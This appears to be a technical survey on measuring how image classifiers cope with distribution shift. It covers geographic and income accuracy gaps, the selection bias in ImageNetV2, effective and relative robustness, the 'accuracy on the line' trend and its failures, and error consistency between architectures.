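Balancing the classes closed about a third of the gap for scenes and a fifth for objects. Accuracy on pictures from Asia rose by 6 points for scenes but only 0.3 points for objects, where the gap narrowed mainly because accuracy on pictures from the US fell. Balancing also removed about a quarter of the classes, so the result for objects is weak evidence that class frequency contributed much to the errors.

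A tester can also check for a prior shift without retraining. If only the class frequencies differ, the probabilities $p_s$ from a well-calibrated classifier can be corrected with the class shares in the source region, $P_s(y)$, and in the target region, $P_t(y)$:

$$p_t(y \mid x) \propto p_s(y \mid x)\,\frac{P_t(y)}{P_s(y)}$$

Suppose a classifier gives a picture 60% for "baseball stadium" and 40% for "railway station". Stadiums make up 3% of the training pictures and 1% of those in the new country, while stations make up 1% and 3%. Multiplying each probability by the class's share in the new country divided by its share in training gives 0.2 for the stadium and 1.2 for the station. The corrected answer is therefore "railway station", with 86%. Errors that remain after this correction probably have another cause.

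GeoNet's evidence on context and design is less direct. Kalluri and colleagues compared the drop in accuracy across groups of object classes. Accuracy fell least for food, such as bottled water and ice cream, which they judged to change little in context or design. It fell considerably for animals, which look the same everywhere but live in different habitats, and for equipment such as brooms and sewing machines, whose designs vary. This fits their account, but they assigned the causes by judgement and did not vary context and design separately.

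A more direct test would be to cut out the objects and place them all on the same plain background. Any remaining gap could not come from the surroundings. Alternatively, people can record how each picture differs from typical ones. For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators compared each of about 14,000 Dollar Street pictures with three typical pictures of the same class and noted differences in pose, size, style and what was hidden. Testers can use such notes to check whether unusual poses or styles are more common among the errors from poorer homes.

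### Whether progress on ImageNet carries over

These gaps might close by themselves as classifiers improve. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested this on 98 models, from small convolutional networks to CLIP models trained on 2 billion image-text pairs. For each test set, they plotted the models' accuracy against their ImageNet accuracy and fitted a straight line. A slope of 0.5 means that a model that scores 10 points higher on ImageNet scores, on average, 5 points higher on the other test.

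| Test set | Slope against ImageNet accuracy | Total improvement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 0.53 | 18.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.37 | 63.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 1.50 | 73.4 |
| ObjectNet | 1.46 | 51.8 |

Accuracy on the three standard robustness tests improved more than 2.5 times as fast as on Dollar Street. Accuracy on GeoDE improved by 33.5 points in total, about half the average improvement on the standard tests.

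The gap between regions did not narrow. On Dollar Street, the gap between Europe and Africa averaged 14.5 points for ResNets and was 17.0 points for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE the figures were 5.0 and 6.5. Across all the models, Dollar Street accuracy rose almost twice as fast for Europe as for Africa. On GeoDE the two rose at similar rates, and the gap showed no clear trend as models improved. Larger models and larger training sets did not reduce the gaps, but the error bars were too wide to establish that scale made them worse.

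Richards and colleagues also report that the Dollar Street gap more than tripled between the weakest models and the best. If the best models have a gap of 17 points, the weakest must have had one of less than 6. This increase is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that gets almost everything wrong has little room for a gap. For example, a classifier that is right 8% of the time in Europe cannot do more than 8 points worse in Africa. The 2.5-point change in the gap from an average ResNet to the best CLIP model is a fairer measure of the trend.

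The slow progress on Dollar Street may also come partly from the labels. To test models limited to ImageNet's classes, the team used an existing list that matches each Dollar Street topic to a class. It pairs "home" with "manufactured home", "toilet" with "toilet seat", "washing clothes/cleaning" with "washing machine" and "doing dishes" with "dishwasher". A picture of a family washing clothes in a basin shows no washing machine, so even an excellent ImageNet model gets it wrong. Such pairs lower average accuracy, probably most for poor homes. The zero-shot CLIP models used the original topic names, which include both "sofa" and "couch", so the weaker and stronger models were often tested slightly differently. The CLIP models still had a 17-point gap, so bad pairings cannot be the only cause.

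One of the team's own experiments supports this suspicion. They took a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21K and retrained only its last layer on Dollar Street pictures:

| | Dollar Street accuracy | Dollar Street gap | GeoDE accuracy | GeoDE gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 23.5% | 17.1 points | 65.4% | 4.9 points |
| After | 76.8% | 5.5 points | 77.0% | 1.6 points |

The earlier layers did not change, so they must already have carried much of the information needed to tell the objects apart. Part of the 53-point gain probably came from learning how Dollar Street uses its labels, and part from learning what the objects look like in more homes. The improvement on GeoDE, whose pictures were not used in the retraining, suggests that the gain did not come only from learning Dollar Street's labels. A repeat of the experiment should keep all pictures from one home in the same split,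 as with bursts from a camera trap.

The conference version, *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2024), has the same main figures but a narrower title. The narrower title is more accurate, because two datasets of mostly household objects cannot represent the real world in general. They do show that a rising ImageNet-R score is poor evidence that the performance gap between Europe and Africa is shrinking.

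### Captions in other languages

Many developers of image-text models have kept only web pictures with English captions for training. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured how much this filtering hurts performance. They trained mid-sized SigLIP models, which work like CLIP but use a different loss, on 10 billion image-text pairs each. Three models used only English captions, three used captions in all languages, and three used the multilingual data with its captions machine-translated into English.

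| Zero-shot accuracy | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |

The translated data raised average accuracy on Dollar Street by only 1.4 points, an average that combines gains for Africa and South America with losses for North America and Europe. The English-only model correctly classified 29.9% of the pictures from homes with up to $200 a month and 62.4% of those from the richest group, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated data, the gap narrowed to 27.4 points. Pouget and colleagues also matched Dollar Street's topics to ImageNet classes, which may inflate the gap but would not explain why it narrowed, since all the models were tested the same way.

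Most of the gain on Dollar Street came when the non-English captions were translated. Leaving them untranslated raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs. The English-only models were better on ImageNet, so a developer who chose training data by ImageNet score would have discarded the pictures that improved accuracy most for poorer households. But models pretrained on the global data and then briefly fine-tuned on English captions could match the English-only models on the standard tests while keeping an advantage on the more diverse ones.

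Larger web datasets also seem to help. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), going from 10 billion to 100 billion training examples produced a statistically significant gain on tests of cultural diversity (p = 0.002), unlike on Western-oriented tests. The gain is unlikely to be chance, but it may be small, and a higher average can go with a wider gap between groups.

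*STAMP* (September 2026) introduces a method for predicting which models will do well on shifted data without using any of that data, and tests it on 1,600 Dollar Street pictures. The predicted ranking of models had a rank correlation of 0.94 with their actual ranking on Dollar Street (1 would be perfect agreement), though ranking them by ImageNet accuracy alone already gave 0.90. But the models the method favoured gained more points on pictures from richer households. The sample covered household incomes from $210 to $1,841 a month, so it left out the poorest group in Pouget's analysis, where accuracy was lowest.

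The developers describe the gains as proportional across groups, which can sound fairer than it is. If accuracy rises by a fifth for everyone, a richer group at 60% reaches 72% and a poorer group at 40% reaches 48%. The gap grows from 20 points to 24, and the poorer group's error rate goes from 1.5 times the richer group's to almost 1.9 times. Testers should publish each group's accuracy so that readers can calculate both the difference and the ratio. Margins of error should come from resampling whole households rather than single pictures.

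## Separating robustness from ordinary accuracy

Models that score higher on ImageNet usually score higher on shifted images too, so a training method that raises accuracy on drawings by five points may simply have made the classifier more accurate overall. To tell whether the method also improved robustness, a tester has to estimate how accurately an ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy would classify the drawings. The method for estimating this grew out of work on ImageNetV2, a test set whose makers had tried to avoid a distribution shift.

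### Repeating ImageNet's collection

By 2019, researchers had been tuning models against the same 50,000 ImageNet test images for almost ten years. The models might have become good at those images but not at new ones, a problem known as *adaptive overfitting*. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked for this by repeating the original collection as closely as they could. They searched Flickr for pictures uploaded in a similar period and showed Mechanical Turk workers grids of 48 candidates for a class, and the workers clicked on the pictures that showed the class. A picture's *selection frequency* is the share of workers who clicked on it.

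The grids also contained some of the original test images, so the team could estimate how often workers selected them. They then picked ten new images per class, 10,000 in all, to match the original set's distribution of selection frequencies in each class.

Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points in most cases. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance cannot explain this, because a score on 10,000 images has a 95% margin of error of at most one point. Adaptive overfitting is also an unlikely cause. Each extra point on the old test set came with 1.11 extra points on the new one (95% interval 1.07 to 1.19), and the ranking of the models hardly changed. If the later, more heavily tuned models had improved mainly on the old images, their gains on the new ones would have shrunk. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison would not detect overfitting that lowered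 every model's accuracy on the new images by about the same amount.

That left some difference between the images. The team made two more test sets from the same pool of candidates, choosing pictures that workers had selected more often:

| How the team chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original distribution | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
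| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from one website, but average accuracy differs by 14 points between the first and the last. The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, slightly below that of the matched set, so by this measure the matched set should have been no harder.

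### How matching can make a test set harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that the matching step had caused most of the drop. With about ten workers per image, the measured selection frequency is only a rough estimate of the share of a very large pool of workers who would select the image. The error goes in a predictable direction because most raw Flickr candidates are worse pictures than those in ImageNet.

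Suppose every picture is either clear, meaning 80% of workers would select it, or doubtful, meaning 60% would. A Flickr pool has 100 clear pictures and 900 doubtful ones, while ImageNet has 900 clear and 100 doubtful. If ten workers see each picture, exactly eight will select it 30% of the time if it is clear and 12% of the time if it is doubtful. About 30 clear and 109 doubtful Flickr pictures will therefore be selected by eight workers, compared with 272 clear and 12 doubtful ones from ImageNet. All of these pictures have a measured selection frequency of 80%, but their true frequency averages 64% for Flickr and 79% for ImageNet. Someone who replaces the ImageNet pictures with the Flickr ones therefore makes the test harder without noticing.

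Engstrom's team exposed the problem by measuring the matched pictures again, showing all of ImageNetV2 and part of the original test set to 40 new workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, although ImageNetV2 had scored slightly higher in the first measurement.

The new workers earned more and needed a good record on the site, so the two experiments were not identical. Engstrom and colleagues therefore looked for the same bias in Recht's own data. When they repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, which makes the estimates noisier, the accuracy gap grew from 12% to 14%. They also matched images using one group of workers, checked the result with the rest, and found that the first group's figures were 2 to 3 points too high.

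To estimate what accuracy would have been without the bias, they reweighted the ImageNetV2 images to match the original set's selection frequencies:

| Correction | Remaining drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 points |
| Reweight by the frequencies from 40 workers | 5.7 points |
| Also remove the leading error from having only 40 workers (the *jackknife*) | 4.6 points |
| Fit a statistical model of the true frequencies | 3.6 points (±1.5) |

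The first correction removes half of the drop, and it is the most conservative because 40 workers still leave some noise. The estimate of 3.6 points depends on the fitted model having roughly the right form, though the team got similar results when they varied its number of free parameters. They suspect that even 3.6 points is too high, because some workers click more readily than others and the model does not account for this.

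Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people classified ImageNet and ImageNetV2 images about equally accurately. The new images could still be harder, because a crowd worker who skips a small or oddly posed lamp in a grid of 48 pictures might well name it correctly when asked about it alone. Most likely, ImageNetV2 has more pictures that are unclear at a glance, and these reduce the accuracy of networks more than that of careful people.

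The drop remains after Engstrom's correction, but its explanation changes. ImageNetV2 is still a shifted test set with valid labels, but it is poor evidence that classifiers fail on new pictures of the same quality. The correction also weakens one argument about overfitting, because the corrected slope is 1.01 (±0.09), no longer clearly above 1. The models still fall close to a line after the correction, and this regularity proved more useful than the size of the drop.

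### The linear trend

Recht and colleagues summarised the uncorrected results with a formula that multiplies a model's original accuracy by 1.11 and subtracts 20.2 points. The table applies it to four of their models. The last, a Fisher-vector model, represents the methods that preceded convolutional networks.

| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNetV2 | Accuracy from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
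| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.5% |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 18.8% |

The formula works well for the better networks but is off by five points for the weakest model. For a model below 18% accuracy, it would give a negative result. Any straight line fitted to plain percentages has this problem somewhere, since accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%.

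Researchers avoid it by stretching the axes before they fit the line. The *logit* of an accuracy $p$ is

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. The *probit*, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, does nearly the same job. It is the inverse of $\Phi$, the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, so a probit of 0 corresponds to 50% and a probit of 1 to about 84%. Both transformations give more room to changes near the ends of the scale. Going from 50% to 51% raises the logit by 0.04, while going from 98% to 99%, which halves the number of errors, raises it by 0.70. Recht and colleagues found that their data fitted a line better on probit axes.

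They also offered a simple model of how such a line could arise. Every model $j$ has a single number $s_j$ for its skill, every image has a difficulty $\tau$, and the model gets the image right with probability $\Phi(s_j - \tau)$. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the model's accuracy on it is

$$\text{acc}_j = \Phi\left(\frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

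The probit of accuracy is then a linear function of skill. This is true of both test sets, so each model's probit on the second set is also a linear function of its probit on the first:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1) + v, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2+1}{\sigma_2^2+1}}, \qquad v = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

A harder second set lowers the line, and a second set with more varied difficulty makes it flatter. Suppose both standard deviations are 1 and the mean difficulty rises by 0.5. A model at 80% falls to 68.7%, a loss of 11.3 points, while a model at 90% falls to 82.3%, a loss of 7.7 points. Both models faced the same shift and differ only in general skill, so comparing raw drops would wrongly make the better model look more robust.

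Recht and colleagues stressed that this was an illustration, not the true explanation. Its main assumption is that a model can be summarized by one number, so no model is especially good at the shifted images. This could hold approximately if, for example, different networks often failed on the same images.

### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues based a measure of robustness on the line. They begin with two models, one that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second has higher shifted accuracy, but it started ten points ahead and its accuracy fell by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

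Let $\beta(x)$ be the shifted accuracy that the line gives for a standard accuracy of $x$. The *effective robustness* of a model $f$ is the difference between its actual shifted accuracy and that figure:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that ordinary models follow the line $\text{logit}(\text{acc}_2) = \text{logit}(\text{acc}_1) - 0.6$. If $\text{acc}_1$ is 80%, its logit is 1.386. Subtracting 0.6 gives 0.786, which converts back to an $\text{acc}_2$ of 68.7%. If $\text{acc}_1$ is 90%, $\text{acc}_2$ is 83.2%.

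| | Standard accuracy | Accuracy from the line | Actual shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 80% | 68.7% | 75% | +6.3 points |
| Second model | 90% | 83.2% | 76% | −7.2 points |

An ordinary model has an effective robustness near zero, whatever its accuracy.

A positive value does not make a training method worth using. Suppose a developer starts with an ordinary model at 80% and 68.7%, applies some treatment, and ends up with 65% and 60%. The line gives 50.5% for a standard accuracy of 65%, so the treated model has an effective robustness of +9.5 points, yet it gets fewer shifted images right than before. Taori and colleagues therefore also define *relative robustness*, the change in shifted accuracy that the treatment produces:

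$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f)$$

Here $f$ is the original model and $f'$ is the treated one. In this example, $\tau$ is −8.7 points. A treatment is useful only if both numbers are positive.

Some models gain effective robustness but lose relative robustness. Taori's team used ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a test made from video, to evaluate ResNet-50s trained on adversarially altered images. A model passes a clip only if it correctly labels every frame in a group of near-identical frames. These ResNet-50s had an average effective robustness of +4.3 points and an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. They did better on the test than other models with the same ordinary accuracy, but worse than a plain ResNet-50.

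A model's maximum effective robustness also depends on its ordinary accuracy. With the invented line, the maximum is 31.3 points for a model at 80% and 8.8 points for a model at 95%. Comparing $\rho$ between models of very different accuracy, or between a mild shift and a severe one, can therefore mislead.

### Which models rose above the line

Taori et al. tested 204 models under 213 conditions, which were mostly synthetic but included seven natural shifts. Of these models, 78 were standard, meaning they were trained on ImageNet-1K with no special attention to robustness. The team used only the standard models to fit each line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under shift, on logit axes, and then checked where the other models fell.

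The fit was almost perfect for ImageNetV2 ($r^2$ = 1.00, where 1 means that every model lies exactly on the line) and close for ObjectNet (0.95). It was looser (0.83) for a set of YouTube frames whose categories do not match ImageNet's well.

Very few models rose above these lines. Among those more accurate than a ResNet-50, the main exceptions had trained on far more data than ImageNet-1K:

| Model | Training data | Effective robustness |
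|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | pictures from 11,000 ImageNet classes | +2.1 points |
| ResNeXt models | 1 billion Instagram pictures | +1.5 points |
| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet plus 300 million Google pictures | +1.1 points |
| ResNet-101 | the same 300 million Google pictures | −0.23 points |

These gains are small. With a gain of 1.1 points, EfficientNet-L2 loses 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of 8.6. The ResNet-101 gained nothing from a collection 300 times the size of ImageNet-1K, so quantity alone was evidently not enough. On ImageNet-R, where ordinary models lose much more and so have more to regain, the best model trained with extra data reached +29.1 points, so an effective robustness figure means little unless the test set is named.

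These results date from 2020, and the testbed contained no zero-shot image-text models. Taori and colleagues' more durable finding is that higher standard accuracy explained many of the improvements on shifted test sets that earlier papers had often presented as gains in robustness. New architectures, for instance, mostly moved models up along the line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under shift.

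### How widely the trend holds

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern beyond ImageNet. They trained more than 3,000 models, many of them on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, and plotted out-of-distribution accuracy against in-distribution accuracy on probit axes.

| Trained on | Tested on | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
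| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of its collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| FMoW-WILDS, early satellite images | later images, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, after pretraining on ImageNet | new camera traps | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, from scratch | new camera traps | 0.536 | 63 |

$R^2$ is the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for, so the typical distance from the line is $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ times the standard deviation of the models' OOD accuracies. If that standard deviation is eight points, models will typically lie about half a point from the line when $R^2$ is 0.996, one point when it is 0.984 and more than five points when it is 0.536. An effective robustness of +3 would therefore stand out on ImageNetV2 or the satellite images, but not on iWildCam for a network trained from scratch.

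The type of model made surprisingly little difference. On CIFAR-10.2, methods much older than deep learning, such as nearest neighbours and random forests, fell on the same line as modern networks. Training for longer, changing the network's size, or using from 1% to 80% of the training pictures only moved models along the line.

Miller and colleagues proposed a theory for this as well. It has two classes, each a round Gaussian cloud of points in a space with $d$ dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their width by $\gamma$, and moves their centres by an amount $\beta$ (a number here, not Taori's function) in a random direction. For any classifier that separates the classes with a flat boundary chosen without knowledge of that direction, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

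$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1)\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the original width of the clouds. The right-hand side is the furthest a classifier is likely to be from a line of slope $\alpha/\gamma$, and it shrinks as $d$ grows. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction the classifier relies on, so the random part of the shift hardly affects the classifier. With $d$ = 100,000, $\beta$ = 0.5 and $\gamma = \sigma$ = 1, the bound is 0.004 on the probit scale at 95% probability.

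The theory helps predict when the line should fail, even though real photographs are not Gaussian clouds. An adversary who knows the classifiers can choose a direction of shift that lowers some classifiers' accuracy much more than others'. Pretraining on other data can give a model information about the direction of the shift, which would lift it above the line. Noise that changes the shape of the clouds as well as their size can also favour some classifiers over others.

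Miller's team tested the last prediction on CIFAR-10. $R^2$ was only 0.44 when they added noise independently to each pixel value, but rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images. This is good evidence that the shape of the noise matters, though it does not explain why lines also appear for new satellite images or new cameras.

### Where the trend fails

Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from five hospitals, is the clearest exception. Among models with about 95% ID accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95%. The spread remained large when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs, and pretraining on ImageNet did not tighten the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. Strong augmentation (random alterations to the training pictures) reduced the spread but did not remove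 it. One possible reason for the spread is that patches from the same slide look alike, so thousands of patches act like a much smaller test set. In an experiment with near-copies of CIFAR-10 pictures, shrinking the effective test set in this way made OOD accuracy more variable.

Effective robustness has no useful meaning for such data, because no line reliably predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. A hospital choosing between two models also has to test both on its own slides instead of relying on their ID accuracy.

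On ImageNet-A, the line relating the two accuracies bends for a different reason. The dataset's creators removed every picture that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. In Taori's tests, models less accurate than a ResNet-50 therefore scored close to chance, while above that accuracy each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. Taori's team fitted separate lines on either side of the bend. A model slightly more accurate than a ResNet-50 can gain dozens of points on ImageNet-A from a small general improvement, and someone who fitted a single straight line could mistake this gain for robustness.

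The trend can reverse under some conditions. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 400 networks on a version of the satellite images in which the region partly predicted the label, giving the networks a shortcut. They also corrupted the training labels with a probability of 0.5. Among the networks that fitted the corrupted labels perfectly, those with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The relationship was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker for networks that trained on the corrupted labels without fitting them fully, for instance because training stopped early. Handwritten digits with misleading colours showed the same pattern once the label noise was high enough.

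A network can fit a wrong label only by memorising details unrelated to the class. These details do little harm on ID data, but they change under the shift, and the predictions change with them. More training data may not help. In a simulation with a simple linear classifier, a larger training set always raised ID accuracy, but it lowered OOD accuracy when some labels were wrong, because it contained more wrong labels to memorise.

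A noise level of 0.5 is far above what most curated datasets contain, and Sanyal and colleagues deliberately built in the shortcut, so their result shows that a reversal is possible, but not that it is common. The risk matters most for people who train large networks to 100% training accuracy on unchecked labels. They should plot their own models before assuming that the one with the best ID score will also be best after a shift.

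### Models with different training data

The measure assumes that the horizontal axis shows in-distribution accuracy. The ImageNet test set provides this for a network trained on ImageNet-1K, but it is a shifted test for a zero-shot model trained on captioned web pictures.

Suppose a web-trained model scores 80% on held-out web pictures, 70% on ImageNet and 68% on drawings. On the invented line, an ImageNet score of 70% corresponds to 56.2% on drawings, so the model's effective robustness is almost +12 points. But its accuracy falls 12 points from web pictures to drawings, about as much as that of the ordinary ImageNet model that fell from 80% on ImageNet to 68.7% on drawings. Most of the web-trained model's apparent advantage arises because its ImageNet score understates its general accuracy.

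In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023) proposed controlling at once for accuracy on several ID test sets chosen to cover the training data of every model compared. In the example, the tester would predict accuracy on drawings from the ImageNet score and the web score together. If ordinary web-trained models with scores of 70% and 80% also get about 68% of the drawings right, the effective robustness is zero. Shi and colleagues report that the large gains of CLIP-like models in earlier work diminish under this measure.

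The correction requires knowing what each model was trained on, which developers do not always disclose. The corrected measure is useful to a researcher who wants to know whether the way a model was built makes it cope better with unfamiliar data. It matters less to a museum that wants to label both photographs and engravings, which can reasonably prefer the web-trained model because it does well on engravings, whatever the reason.

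Miller and colleagues found that pretraining does not always move models off the line relating accuracy on the original distribution to accuracy under shift. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or on the satellite images gained both kinds of accuracy but stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On iWildCam, fine-tuned networks followed a different line, whose position depended partly on weight decay, a training setting that keeps the weights small. The baseline for a pretrained model therefore has to be set separately for each task.

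### A ratio with the same name

Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, defines "effective robustness" as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, and warns that this differs from Taori and Miller's definition. The ratio is simpler because it needs no baseline models. When two models have the same ID accuracy, both definitions rank them in the same order.

Effective robustness, in Taori's sense, and the ratio of OOD to ID accuracy can disagree when models differ in ID accuracy. Two models that lie exactly on the hypothetical line, with ID accuracies of 80% and 90%, both have an effective robustness of zero. Their ratios are 0.859 and 0.924, so the more accurate model appears more robust by that measure.

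The two measures of effective robustness conflict in Ponnock's own results. He trained small vision transformers to imitate a teacher network's attention maps, which record how strongly each patch of an image draws on the others. The ratio rose with the length of training (correlation 0.978), but the distance from a fitted line tended to fall. The claim that "effective robustness increases with training" could therefore mislead a reader who doesn't know the formula, so anyone comparing figures between papers has to check it first.

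### What to report

Both accuracies should appear next to any value of $\rho$, because an excellent model and a poor one can both have a $\rho$ of +6 points. If the claim is about a training method, the report should also give both accuracies for the model trained without that method, so that readers can calculate $\tau$.

The standard accuracy has to cover the same classes as the shifted test set. A ResNet-50 scores 76% on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and 92.1% on the 200 in ImageNet-R, which correspond to shifted accuracies of 63.5% and 86.5% on the invented line. Using the wrong standard accuracy would change the effective robustness by 23 points, more than almost any real treatment achieves. ImageNetV2 covers every class, but it has three versions, and the result depends on which one the tester used.

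Margins of error matter because many claimed gains are small. For a model at 80% on 10,000 images, the 95% margin is about 0.8 points, so a value like the ResNet-101's −0.23 is indistinguishable from zero. Taori and colleagues sensibly used 99.5% intervals for their 204 models, since about ten 95% intervals would miss the true value by chance. A tester can compare two models more precisely by resampling the test images many times and scoring both models on each resample, as Ponnock did with 10,000 resamples. The effect of images that are hard for both models then largely cancels out.

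Readers need to know which baseline models produced the line, what data they trained on, how the axes were transformed and how well the line fits. The baseline should leave out models with robustness treatments, which would raise the line and hide the effect under study. It should also include models both less and more accurate than the new one, because extending the line beyond the models that define it is guesswork. A scatter plot of all the models shows most of this. If the baseline models do not fall near a line, as on Camelyon17, the tester should report the two accuracies and leave out $\rho$.

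## Checking whether different architectures fail on the same images

The linear trend would be easy to explain if networks differed mainly in how many images they get right, and much less in which ones. Some early evidence comes from ImageNet-A, whose makers kept only photographs that two ResNet-50 networks had misclassified and then tested other networks on them.

### Images that defeat networks outside the filter

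Hendrycks and colleagues tested 27 networks on ImageNet-A, including these:

| Network | Design | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | convolutional, from 2012 | 1.8% |
| VGG-19 | convolutional, no skip connections | 2.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | convolutional, each layer linked to many earlier ones | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | same design as the filter | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152 | deeper version of the filter's design | 6.1% |
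| Res2Net-152 | ResNet with blocks that work at several scales | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | vision transformer | 28.2% |

None of these networks took part in the filtering. If AlexNet's mistakes were independent of ResNet-50's, the filter would not have lowered AlexNet's accuracy. AlexNet gets 56.5% of ordinary ImageNet test images right, so its score of 1.8% on the filtered images is strong evidence that the two networks fail on many of the same images.

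Hendrycks and colleagues had reason to expect fewer shared failures between models. They cite a 2019 test of physical common sense in which GPT-1, a weaker language model than BERT, did not reliably fail on the examples BERT got wrong.

The most informative comparison is between DenseNet-121 and the new ResNet-50, because they have similar accuracy on ordinary images but connect their layers differently. Of the 7,500 images in ImageNet-A, the number they classify correctly differs by about one. If ImageNet-A were difficult mainly because of quirks in the ResNet design, DenseNet-121 should have done noticeably better.

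### The objection about the filter model

The scores also depend on how strong a network is compared with the filter. They stay near chance for networks whose ordinary accuracy is below a ResNet-50's and climb steeply for networks above it. Taori and colleagues concluded from this pattern that adversarial filtering does not necessarily produce a harder shift, and that the resulting test can be hard only for models from the time it was made.

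They draw a parallel with Swag, a test of everyday reasoning about text whose makers also filtered out the examples that existing models could solve. When Swag appeared, the best model scored 59%, compared with 85% for a human expert. BERT reached 86% two months later.

Filtering with ResNet-50 selected images that expose weaknesses common to networks of about its own strength, across several convolutional designs. But the set also partly reflects ResNet-50's own failures, and weaker networks score so near chance that any differences between them are hidden. AlexNet and VGG-19 both score about 2%, so the set can hardly show whether one of them handles cluttered backgrounds, for example, better than the other.

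A fairer test would filter the photographs with several model families and hold one out for scoring. For example, the tester could pick a ResNet, a vision transformer and an image-text model of about equal ordinary accuracy, and set aside a random sample of the photographs before filtering. The tester would then keep only the remaining photographs that both the ResNet and the transformer get wrong, score the image-text model on them, and repeat the process with each of the other families held out.

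A held-out network's score on the filtered set needs to be compared with its accuracy on the unfiltered sample and with the scores of freshly trained networks from the filtering families, which should do badly. Suppose the held-out network scores 85% on the unfiltered sample and 20% on the filtered set, where the fresh networks score 5%. Most of the failures would then be common to all the families, and the 15-point gap between the held-out and fresh networks would measure how far the set is biased against the filters. People would still have to check the labels, because filtering with more models concentrates labelling errors even further.

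### Counting shared mistakes

Filtering is an indirect way to find shared mistakes. With two finished networks and one test set, a tester can count them.

Equal accuracy does not show whether two networks fail on the same images. If each labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly, their two sets of 200 errors could be identical or not overlap at all. The raw rate of agreement is not much more informative, since two networks that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of the images even if they never fail on the same one.

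Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with *error consistency*. It applies Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare two people's ratings, to right and wrong answers. If the networks have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and make their errors independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share $c_{\text{exp}}$ of the images. Kappa compares this with the observed share $c_{\text{obs}}$:

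$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2) \qquad\qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two networks that are each 80% accurate would by chance both be right on 64% of images and both be wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 88%, kappa is (0.88 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.625. The table applies these figures to 1,000 images.

| | Independent errors | 88% agreement |
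|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 740 |
| Only the first right | 160 | 60 |
| Only the second right | 160 | 60 |
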